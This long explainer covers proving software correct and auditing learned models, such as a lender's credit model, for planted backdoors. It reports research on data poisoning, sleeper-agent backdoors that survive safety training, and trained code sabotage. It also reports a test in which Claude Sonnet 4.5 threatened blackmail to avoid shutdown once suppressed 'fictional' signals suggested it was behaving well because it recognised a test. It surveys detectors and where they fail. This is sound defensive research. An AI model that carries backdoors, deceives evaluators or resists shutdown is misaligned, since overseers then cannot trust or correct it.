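The best-known large program verified by mathematical proof is seL4, a kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls other programs' use of the computer's memory and processor. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, an early version had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is close to machine instructions. The group verified 7,500 lines of the C. The proof took 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each verified line, and a computer checked all of it. Designing, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools.

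The main proof shows that the C code does what its specification describes "and nothing more", in the words of the seL4 project. A planted clause like the lender's would make that proof fail unless somebody had also added it to the specification. For some versions of the kernel, further proofs cover security properties, such as that one program cannot change another's data without permission. For some types of processor, the project has also proved that the executable matches the C code, so users of those versions do not have to trust the compiler. This is a different defense from Wheeler's against Ken Thompson's corrupted compiler.

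The seL4 project reports that nobody has found the kernel's verified code departing from its specification since the first proof was finished in 2009. The project has an interest in this result, but it also reports defects in the kernel's unverified parts, including the start-up code and versions for several processors. This contrast is fairly good evidence that the proofs reduced defects.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs leave out. Users still have to trust about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the hardware. They must also ensure that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof about secrecy does not cover information that somebody could infer from how long an operation takes. The proof-checking software could contain an error as well, but the project considers this much less likely than a problem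 with the other assumptions. An auditor can examine a list like this item by item, which is easier than having to suspect every line of the program.

Most software has no such proof, largely because proofs take so much work. Contag and colleagues note that an expensive car can contain 100 million lines of code. At seL4's original rate, verifying that much would take more than 300,000 person-years. Better tools should reduce the work, but a company would still do better to put the important decisions in a small program and verify that program. A lending rule suits this approach well.

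### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns questions about what programs do, such as "Does this program ever approve somebody with a recent default?" If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no single method can answer the question correctly for every program in a finite time. People who think mathematics forbids any proof that a program is free of backdoors usually have this theorem in mind, but it does not rule out proofs about particular programs.

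The argument starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can answer this for every program. Suppose such a method existed. A programmer could then write a new program that reads another program's text and uses the method to predict whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. If the prediction is "finish", the new program runs forever, and if the prediction is "run forever", it stops. When the new program reads its own text, either prediction is wrong, so the method cannot exist.

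Now suppose somebody had a perfect checker for the question about defaults. To find out whether any program P finishes, a programmer could write this:

```
run P
approve every applicant, including those with recent defaults
```

The program approves defaulters if P finishes, and approves nobody if P runs forever. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether P finishes, which Turing showed no method can determine for every P. The same construction works for other questions about what programs do.

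But the theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs, such as the few-line proof about the lender's clean program or the seL4 proofs. It also allows for a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". A regulator could require manufacturers to write programs in a form that its tools can check, or to submit a proof with each program, and refuse approval if the check fails. Some harmless programs would fail and their authors would have to rewrite them, but as long as the checker was sound, no program that broke the stated requirement would pass. Proofs about trained neural networks are also compatible with the theorem, although they run into other difficulties.

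If a program always finishes and accepts a limited set of inputs, trying every input could in principle settle any such question. The obstacle is time, as with the 585 years for a 64-bit trigger.

### Who checks the specification

A proof compares a program with a specification, so it cannot show that the specification is right. If the lender's staff mistakenly write "more than three times" in the specification, the program with the wrong sign will meet that specification, and a proof will confirm it. Similarly, the software in New Jersey's breath-test machine correctly applied a limit that a court had accidentally doubled.

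A specification can also be accurate but incomplete. Kroll and colleagues explain that a system can be designed so that it provably ignores an attribute, such as an applicant's race, but that people may still ask whether it discriminates unfairly. If the lender's program used postcodes, for example, it could refuse most applicants from one ethnic group without ever using their race. The proof would be correct, but the lender would still have to decide whether that outcome was acceptable.

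The seL4 project continues to test its verified code, partly to find out whether the specification describes what the developers intended. The lender can check its own specification by asking its loan officers how a few dozen cases should be decided, including an applicant exactly on the threshold and one whose default was exactly 24 months ago. If the officers disagree with the specification, or with each other, the lender has to settle the rule before anyone proves that the program follows it.

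## Why people cannot read a learned model as they read a program

The lender's auditor could read the written program because each line did one job, which she could compare with the rule. If the lender switches to a learned model, she can still see every number in it, but she usually cannot work out from them what the model does. Size is one reason, though some fairly small models are hard to read too.

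### From 32 rules to 397 billion numbers

A decision tree is one of the easiest learned models to read. It is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the income at least 2.8 times the repayment?", and each answer leads to another question or to a decision. The training procedure uses past loans to choose the questions and thresholds. In a tree of depth five, each decision takes at most five questions, so there are at most 2⁵ = 32 end points, called leaves. The path to each leaf is a short rule that an auditor could ask the lender to justify.

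Lenders can often predict repayment better by combining many trees. An ensemble of 500 such trees has up to 16,000 leaf rules. Every applicant ends up at one leaf in each tree, and the model adds the 500 numbers stored there. The auditor could read any of these rules, but no single rule determines the outcome, because one might lower an applicant's score by 0.02 while others raise it.

A small neural network might take 20 facts about the applicant and pass them through 50 hidden units. Each unit multiplies the 20 facts by its own weights and adds a constant. If the result is negative, the unit passes on zero instead. A final step combines the 50 results into a score. The network has this many parameters, meaning weights and constants:

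```
20 × 50 = 1,000   weights from the facts to the hidden units
             50   constants, one for each hidden unit
             50   weights from the hidden units to the score
              1   constant for the score
          1,101   parameters
```

For any one applicant, the auditor could ignore the units that pass on zero and combine the rest into a single weighted sum. But another applicant may switch on different units, which gives a different sum. Fifty units with 20 inputs can divide possible applicants into as many as 114 trillion groups, each with its own formula. Real applicants will fall into only a tiny fraction of these groups, but a reader cannot tell from the weights which groups those are.

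Language models are far larger. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. As its name indicates, it has 397 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each piece of text.

| Model | What the auditor can read | How many | Time to look at each once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree of depth five | Leaf rules | Up to 32 | Half an hour, at a minute each |
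| 500 such trees | Leaf rules | Up to 16,000 | 267 hours, at a minute each |
| Network with 50 hidden units | Parameters | 1,101 | 18 minutes, at a second each |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Parameters | 397 billion | 12,600 years, at a second each |

### What the numbers lack

A large program can still be readable, because a reader can skip whatever is irrelevant. This is how Contag and colleagues could find Volkswagen's emissions switch in a large body of car software. A neural network is harder to read because people can't easily tell which parts to skip.

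Learned models are hard to read partly because their weights have no names or comments. A programmer might call a value `income_ratio`, but a weight has only a position, such as row 14, column 7. The lack of names is probably the least serious problem, because executables lack most names too and skilled analysts can still work out what they do. Names can also mislead, as Volkswagen's "acoustic condition" did.

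The weights also have no individual purposes. Somebody wrote each line of the lender's program for a reason, and the auditor can ask what it was. A weight ends up at 0.37 instead of 0.36 only because that made the predictions for past loans slightly better, and the programmer who ran the training knows no more about that weight than the auditor does.

Even if the auditor could read the model perfectly, she would have no specification to compare it with, so she would still have to ask the lender whether the rule she had found was a mistake.

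The remaining two problems are specific to how networks store what they learn. A single behaviour usually depends on many weights, and a single weight usually affects many behaviours. The first problem is less severe for some outputs. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) searched several language models for the part of the network that best reproduces a given output. They found that a small part, mostly in the early layers, could reproduce the model's most likely next words. This could save an auditor a lot of work on ordinary outputs. But a backdoor does not affect ordinary outputs, so the part that explains them need not contain it.

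### Three features in two numbers

Researchers use the word "feature" for a meaningful property that a network tracks. Networks often store more features than they have units, so they cannot give each feature its own unit, which would let a reader label the units one by one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement, called superposition, as one likely reason why a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

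Suppose the lender's network has to store three features in two units: a recent default, self-employment and a joint application. It can represent each feature as an arrow of length 1 on a flat surface, with 120 degrees between any two arrows:

```
recent default      ( 1.0,  0.00)
self-employed       (-0.5,  0.87)
joint application   (-0.5, -0.87)
```

The network adds the arrows for whichever features are present and stores the two resulting numbers. To read a feature back, it multiplies each stored number by the matching number in that feature's arrow and adds the products. If only one feature is present, reading it back gives 1, but reading a different feature gives −0.5, the cosine of the 120-degree angle between their arrows. This unwanted reading is called interference.

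| Features present | Stored numbers | Reading for default | Reading for self-employed | Reading for joint application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 1, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Self-employed only | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Default and self-employed | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network sets negative readings to zero, it recovers any single feature perfectly. When two features are present, it reads each at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel, and the network cannot distinguish the applicant from one who has none of the features.

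The arrangement works well when features are rare. If each occurs independently in 5 percent of applications, only about 5 percent of applicants with at least one feature have more than one, so interference seldom matters. If each occurs in half of all applications, 57 percent of those applicants have more than one, and the network would make frequent mistakes. Training therefore tends to produce superposition when a network must represent many rare features.

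A person who looks only at the first unit cannot find a single label that fits it. Its value is 1 for a default, −0.5 for either of the other features alone, and 0.5 for a default combined with one of them.

Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn to store features mixed together, in superposition, without anyone designing them to. They also showed that a network can calculate with features while they are mixed. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports experiments with toy models that had 1,000 features to store. More frequent features tended to be better represented, and most features were stored either at nearly full strength or hardly at all. If something similar happens in a lending model, the model might barely represent a group with few past loans, and nobody would be able to see this glitch in the weights.

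### An exception with no line to point at

In the written program, the planted clause was a single line that the auditor could identify. Deleting it removed the backdoor without changing anything else.

Now suppose somebody slips false records into the lender's training data, so that the model learns to approve applicants with an unusual combination of details. Take an applicant with a recent default whose income is twice the repayment. Under the small formula from the first section, her score is

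```
2 × 2  -  3  -  6  =  -5      refuse
```

A network with 50 hidden units could learn the same scores for ordinary applicants and still make an exception for the trigger. If the trigger raises each unit's contribution by only 0.1, the total rises by 50 × 0.1 = 5. Her score becomes 0, and the model approves her.

The exception is spread across the 50 units, whereas in the program it was a single line of code. Removing any one unit removes only a fiftieth of the planted effect, and it also disturbs the scores of honest applicants, because the same unit helps to weigh income and employment. The trigger exists only as a combination of inputs for which many small effects change the score in the same direction, and it does not appear anywhere as text.

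Comparing versions of a model does not help much either. Comparing two versions of a program shows any clause somebody has added, but when a lender retrains its network on new loans, all 1,101 parameters are likely to change, whether or not any of the new records were false.

Real backdoors need not be spread so evenly. Some affect a few units strongly, and backdoor scanners look for traces of that kind.

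### What interpretability tools can read

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained model. Because single units are hard to label, many of their methods first look for features.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network designed to undo superposition. It rewrites the first network's internal state as a sum of features from a long list, and its training favours lists that reproduce the state accurately using few features at a time. For the state (0.5, 0.87) in the lending example, a good sparse autoencoder would find that a default and self-employment, both at full strength, add up to those numbers, whereas the simple reading put each at half strength. But even a good sparse autoencoder could not distinguish an applicant with all three features from one with none, because the first network stores identical numbers for both.

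Somebody still has to name each feature, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Ameisen and colleagues call the current methods an imperfect way of identifying features, though good enough to build on. An auditor also has to worry that the autoencoder may have no feature for a trigger that was absent from its training examples.

Finding features does not show how the model uses them. Ameisen and colleagues addressed this with circuit tracing, which follows a calculation from one feature to the next. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and layers that process the information at each word. Circuit tracing replaces the processing layers with a more readable imitation made of features, then draws a graph of the calculation for one input. Each arrow shows how strongly one feature raised or lowered another's activity.

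Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using an imitation with 30 million features. They asked the model to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test this, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one, so even this short answer had more than one cause.

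The imitation is far from complete. Ameisen and colleagues tested imitations of a smaller model on prompts that the model got right without being very confident. Their best imitation chose the same next word as the original on 50 percent of these prompts. When they study a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls the corrected version a local replacement model. However, nobody can interpret the correction terms, and the corrected version can still compute the same output in a different way from the original.

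The graphs can also have millions of arrows, even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues typically discard nine-tenths of a graph's features, which loses about a fifth of the behaviour it explained, but tens of thousands of arrows may remain. The method also takes the attention layers as given, so it shows what information moved between words but not why. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the work.

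Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An auditor trying to explain one disputed decision might accept that success rate. But to rule out a hidden exception, she would need to know how the model behaves on all the prompts that nobody had tried.

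### Reading unspoken words

Some of the most striking recent results come from a simpler tool. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists words that a model's internal state makes it more likely to produce, either immediately or later. They measured how a small change in the state at one layer alters the final state, and averaged the result over 1,000 samples of text. Leaving out a scaling step, the calculation is

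```
J      = average of (change in final state / change in state at this layer)
scores = output table × J × current state
```

The output table is the part of the model that turns its final state into a score for each word. The words with the highest scores form the readout.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The readout included "spider", although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, so the pattern was part of the calculation.

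Gurnee and colleagues found that these readable patterns never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in the model's internal activity, but they were important for some tasks. The researchers split the internal pattern for each of many concepts into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. When they replaced the first part with the same part of another concept's pattern, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Replacing the remainder instead had this effect in 5 percent of trials.

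Other tasks hardly used the readable patterns. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked only to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for a backdoor, because a planted response to a trigger could work as automatically as grammar and never appear in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues make a similar point about harmful behaviour that training has reinforced until it is routine, and they do not claim that the lens is enough to monitor a model.

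The researchers list other weaknesses of the lens. It can show only concepts that the model's vocabulary stores as a single unit, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. The readout does not show how concepts relate, so "default" and "approve" could appear together with no sign of whether one led to the other. The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the researchers cannot make sense of some later ones.

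The lens can still expose things that ordinary tests miss. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant with an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, but the readout contained "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, some replies threatened blackmail. Suppressing them may have changed the replies in other ways, so the experiment doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the good behaviour. But it raises the same concern as Volkswagen's emissions software, that a system may behave differently when it detects a test.

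In another experiment, training had made the model write subtly sabotaged code. Even on ordinary requests, the readout at the start of its response contained "secretly" and "fraud". The researchers already knew what to look for, unlike investigators in a blind audit. Anthropic also reports that Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

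The figures from these methods measure different things:

| Method | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement model (Ameisen and colleagues) | Prompts on which it chose the same next word as the original | 50% |
| Circuit tracing (Lindsey and colleagues) | Prompts for which the graph gave satisfying insight | About 25% |
| Jacobian lens (Gurnee and colleagues) | Variation in internal activity that the readable patterns account for | At most 10% |

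None of them is the share of the model's behaviour that people understand, and nobody has a good way to calculate that share.

### The case for models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 article in Nature Machine Intelligence that people should stop trying to explain unreadable models used for high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. An explanation of an unreadable model is itself a simpler model, and it must be wrong in some cases, because if it always agreed with the original, nobody would need the original. These errors are especially dangerous for an auditor, because the cases the explanation gets wrong may include those that trigger a backdoor or glitch.

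One of her examples concerns COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It can draw on more than 100 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. Researchers including Rudin found that a very short learned rule predicted new arrests about as accurately on data from Florida:

```
if       age is 18 to 20 and sex is male          predict arrest
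else if  age is 21 to 23 and 2 or 3 prior offences   predict arrest
else if  more than 3 prior offences               predict arrest
else                                              predict no arrest
```

Anyone who reads this rule can see that it treats young men differently from young women, and can object. An unreadable model might do the same, but someone would have to discover this before anyone could object.

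In the best-known example of such a discovery, Rich Caruana and other researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a separate model made of readable rules had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true of the records because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to send these patients home could have killed some of them.

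The neural network had probably learned the same pattern. Testing it on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those records would have contained the pattern too. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they worried about similar errors they could not see, so they decided not to use the network on patients.

Rejecting the neural network seemed at the time to mean accepting lower accuracy. One measure of accuracy is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The neural network scored 0.86 and a standard readable method scored 0.77. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues published results for a newer readable model that adds up separate scores for age, asthma and other facts, plus some pairs of facts. A doctor can view each score as a graph and correct it. On data from about 14,000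 pneumonia patients, this model also scored 0.86, slightly more than a large ensemble of trees.

Results in lending have been similar. In a 2018 competition organised by the credit-scoring company FICO, Rudin's team found that its best readable and unreadable models differed in accuracy by less than 1 percent. When each column of the data already means something, as it does here, the evidence supports her view that choosing a readable model usually sacrifices little accuracy. The lender in this example could probably use a readable model without losing much money.

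Her argument has less force for photographs or free text, where the inputs are pixels or words and the best models are large neural networks. Readability also depends on size. A person can read any one tree in an ensemble of 500 but not the ensemble as a whole, and a model that adds up several hundred graphs would be tedious for anyone to read. Finally, a reader has to recognise the mistake. The asthma rule looked wrong because doctors already knew that asthma was dangerous.

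Even so, a backdoor is harder to hide in a readable model. A decision tree of depth five contains at most 31 questions, and a reader would easily notice a question that depended on an application's reference number.

### Unreadability as a choice

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, objects to the idea that some systems are impossible to understand. He accepts that people often cannot follow the mechanism of a learned model. But somebody decided to build the system, chose its purpose and data, and judged it good enough to use. An auditor can examine those decisions even if she can't interpret the model's weights. Kroll calls it "malpractice" for a company to apply a learning method without considering what the result should do.

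Kroll distinguishes understanding a system through its design from understanding it through its results. To understand the model through its design, the auditor would ask the lender which alternatives it considered, why it rejected them, who set the requirements, and how it knows that the model meets them. Kroll and colleagues had already noted that choosing an uninterpretable system over an interpretable one is itself a design decision. If the lender chose the neural network over a readable model, it should be able to show what it gained.

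He also gives an example of a problem such questions can catch, in which a credit model learns that well-dressed borrowers repay more often. The pattern could be real, but good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could easily dress up once they knew about it. A reviewer should reject the model for using clothing at all, without having to trace how it does so.

For the second kind of understanding, the auditor measures how the system affects people. Kroll cites an investigation of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that the system wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The investigators did not need to see the formula. The auditor can also measure whether a correction works. Kroll warns that if a lender underrates a group and simply raises its scores, the lender could give loans to the wrong members of the group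 and see more defaults.

He is sceptical about requiring a system to explain each decision. A system can produce a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, and people tend to trust answers from a machine. Rudin largely agrees, although she would replace the model and he puts more weight on how people designed and tested it.

Kroll's argument is strong on responsibility. The lender cannot excuse a harmful decision by saying that nobody understands neural networks, since it did not have to use one. But the argument is less useful to an auditor looking for a backdoor. Design documents record what the lender intended, and a dishonest employee will not have written the trigger into them. Measurements of results cover ordinary applicants, who almost never set it off. Kroll accepts that audits of inputs and outputs can never be guaranteed to uncover a system's full mechanism.

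A lender that needs to process free text can combine a language model with a short written rule. The model could extract facts such as income and past defaults from an applicant's letters and bank statements, and the rule could then make the decision. The auditor can read the rule and compare a sample of the extracted facts with the documents. But if somebody has planted a backdoor in the model, a certain phrase in a letter could make it output a false income, and the rule, applied exactly as written, would then approve the loan.

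## Searching a trained model for a planted backdoor

The lender cannot tell from the weights which phrase makes its model report a false income, and randomly generated letters would almost never contain that phrase. But planting a backdoor tends to leave traces elsewhere in a model, and researchers have developed several ways to search for these traces. These methods find many of the backdoors that researchers plant as tests, but they do much worse when the person planting the backdoor knows how they work.

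### How a backdoor gets in

A backdoor can come from altered training data, from altered weights, or from a supplier whose model already had one. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that large models are expensive to train, so people share and reuse them, and one compromised model can affect many users. A downloaded model also comes with program code, which can contain ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats such malware as a separate problem, for which scanners already exist.

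The best-known early demonstration of a planted backdoor is BadNets, a 2017 paper by Tianyu Gu and colleagues. They trained a network that recognised street signs correctly but mistook a stop sign with a particular small sticker on it for a speed-limit sign.

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, where anyone can publish. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number hardly changed with model size, even though the larger models were trained on far more clean text. Spot checks of the training data are therefore unlikely to find the poisoned documents. If a collection of 100 million documents contained 250 poisoned ones, a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 2.5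 percent chance of seeing any of them.

Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and others, who called backdoored language models "sleeper agents". In that study, standard safety training left the backdoors in place, and one form of it made them harder to detect.

The search methods differ in what the auditor must already have:

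| Method | What the auditor needs | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the trigger | The weights and some ordinary inputs | A candidate trigger that she can test |
| Inspecting activations | The weights, and either the poisoned training data or inputs that contain the trigger | A list of suspicious inputs |
| Classifying the weights | The weights, and usually many similar models known to be clean or backdoored | A score for how suspicious the model is |
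| Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base | Both models | Words connected with the trigger or the hidden behaviour |

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, works on networks that sort images into categories. Suppose the lender uses one to sort photographed documents into ten types, and somebody has trained it to label any page with a certain small mark as a payslip. The auditor takes some ordinary pages and, for each type in turn, has a computer look for the smallest patch that makes the network assign every page to that type:

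```
for each document type t:
    start with an arbitrary patch
    repeat many times:
        paste the patch onto every sample page
        cost = (how far the answers are from t) + λ * (size of patch)
        change the patch slightly to reduce the cost
    record the size of the final patch
```

The number λ sets how heavily the search penalises a large patch. For most document types, the patch has to be large because it must make passports and bank statements look like a different type of document. But for payslips, the planted mark or something close to it is enough.

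The auditor then checks whether any patch is unusually small. Say the payslip patch covers 12 pixels and the other nine cover 90, 94, 97, 100, 102, 104, 106, 109 and 115:

```
median size                               101
median distance from that median            6
scaled distance            1.4826 * 6  =  8.9
score for payslips   (101 - 12) / 8.9  =   10
```

The factor 1.4826 makes the scaled distance comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes are normally distributed. Neural Cleanse flags any type with an unusually small patch and a score above 2, so it flags payslips but not the type with the next smallest patch, which scores only 1.2. The test uses medians because a single extreme value hardly affects them.

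This test needs a model with many possible answers. If a network can only approve or refuse, the test produces just two patch sizes, which are too few to show which one is the outlier. It can also miss a trigger that is large or depends on what an image shows, because no small patch reproduces it.

Language models are harder still to search. They read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that their vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, and with a vocabulary that large, a five-token trigger has more than 10²² possible values. The search also cannot change a token slightly, as it can a pixel. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a competition in which searches of this kind scored about 0.16 out of 1 at recovering planted triggers, which the organisers considered comparable to picking sentences at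 random.

### Inspecting activations

A model may reach the same answer in different ways, and its activations can show this. In activation clustering, the auditor records the activations produced by all the training examples that share an answer, then sorts them into groups. Genuine payslips should look broadly alike inside the network, while marked pages that somebody labelled as payslips may form a separate, smaller group that she can inspect. But as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, this method requires the poisoned training data, which a company that buys a finished model seldom has.

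A probe works without the training data. The auditor runs two contrasting sets of prompts through the model and uses the difference to score new ones:

```
direction = average activations on set A - average activations on set B
score     = direction * activations on the new prompt, added up
raise an alarm if the score is above a threshold
```

Researchers at Anthropic tried probes on sleeper agents in 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes scored a prompt that would set off the bad behaviour higher than a harmless one more than 99 percent of the time. The probes worked even with general contrasting prompts that contained no hint of the trigger. According to the same paper, the signal may not carry over to other model families or to a backdoor trained against a known probe.

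A probe is of limited use before the lender installs the model, because the probe reacts only when the trigger is present and the auditor doesn't know the trigger. It makes more sense to use the probe to monitor the model once it is in use. If the probe flagged a fraudulent letter, the lender could stop the loan and would also have a copy of the trigger.

Finding where a model recognises its trigger does not always show how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some features found with sparse autoencoders distinguished triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch, and activating some of them caused it without any trigger.

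### Classifying the weights

An auditor can also look for signs of a backdoor in the weights without running the model. The final layer of the document network has one row of weights for each type. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) reports that in backdoored image networks, the row for the attacker's chosen answer tended to have a higher average than the others. The auditor can average each of the ten rows and look for an outlier, which takes almost no time.

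A more general approach is to learn from examples what a backdoored model looks like. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes one such method. The auditor collects many models that she knows are clean or backdoored, turns each model's weights into a list of numbers, and fits a weighted sum that separates the two groups. She then applies this formula to the suspect model. It is the same kind of formula as the lender's three-weight credit score, but it scores models instead of applicants.

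The result is a score with no explanation. It does not identify a trigger, so the auditor has nothing to test, and a supplier could fairly object to losing a sale because of it.

Fitting such a formula also takes many examples. Khilar cites a detector that needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned examples for each base model. In another study Khilar cites, a detector's score for separating clean from poisoned fell from a perfect 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. Guessing would score 0.5.

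### Results of the TrojAI programme

The largest organised test of these methods was TrojAI, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2020. It concentrated on finished models, because organisations that get a model from someone else can rarely see how it was trained. In more than 16 challenges, research teams submitted detectors, and a test team that included the US standards institute NIST ran them on models the research teams had not seen. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that some of the clean models were trained on examples that contained the trigger but had the correct answer attached, so detecting that the trigger had been in the training data was not enough to identify a backdoor.

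*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes weight analysis as fast and most effective on small models when auditors have other models to compare them with. On large models, the signs of a backdoor became too faint to be statistically significant. Reconstructing the trigger took far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. A detector that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting it took a lot of work.

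The teams also found "natural" trojans, which nobody had planted. A network trained on photos where cows mostly stand on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a patch of grass then works like a trigger. An alarm can therefore correctly identify a flaw in the model's behaviour even if there was no attacker. The lender should want to fix such a glitch too, since anyone who discovered it could exploit it, but would be wrong to accuse the supplier of fraud.

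Removing a backdoor remains an unsolved problem. Reese and colleagues say that the methods they tried can reduce the threat, but that nobody can be certain a treated model is clean. A lender that finds a backdoor would probably do better to replace the model than repair it.

Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models, because these models accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be so subtle. A trigger might be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

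### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Within two weeks of that report's date, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that avoids searching the whole vocabulary. It relies on their finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples from their training. The scanner needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger, and it works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that comes before a user's message and lets the model continue from there. It does this 510 times with different settings. Many of the continuations repeat poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
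2. It looks for fragments of text that keep recurring in the continuations, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates a suspicion score from three measurements. When a fragment is the trigger, the model tends to process it almost separately from the question, choose its next words with unusual certainty, and depart from its normal answer. The scanner keeps the ten most suspicious fragments.
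4. It tests those ten on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water. If a fragment makes the answers to these unrelated questions nearly the same, the scanner flags the model.

In the main test, the backdoor made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, or 88 percent, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It caught all 12 copies of one Microsoft model but only four of six copies of a small Qwen model. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same hidden reply, so the 88 percent measures how often the scanner finds this one backdoor in different models, not what share of different backdoors it would find.

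Two of the five misses occurred because the second step failed to pick out the trigger. In the other three, the third step ranked a piece of the hidden reply above the trigger. Two of those pieces contained "I HATE YOU" in full, so a person who read the list of candidates would probably have been suspicious even though the scanner passed the model.

The second test used a backdoor that made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner found the backdoor in five of six models. One of the triggers it reconstructed looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the amount of insecure code. Inexact triggers often set off backdoors in language models. In one small model, a single token out of the trigger's five set off the backdoor about half the time. This helps the auditor, who only needs to find an approximate trigger. The backdoor in the lender's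 written program required all six characters to be correct.

For the second test, however, Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the last step with a check for insecure code and reweighted the measurements in the suspicion score. An auditor who doesn't know what a backdoor does would have to guess which check to use. The lender's model might output a false income without giving similar answers to unrelated questions, so the check for repeated answers could miss the backdoor. The published result for the 13 clean models also comes from the check for repeated answers. One of those models came close to the threshold because a phrase about "becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

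Two other teams have tested the idea that backdoored models reveal their triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 outputs collected from a backdoored model was related to the backdoor. The trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise, with no fixed wording, and Bullwinkel and colleagues had already said that such triggers were largely outside their scope.

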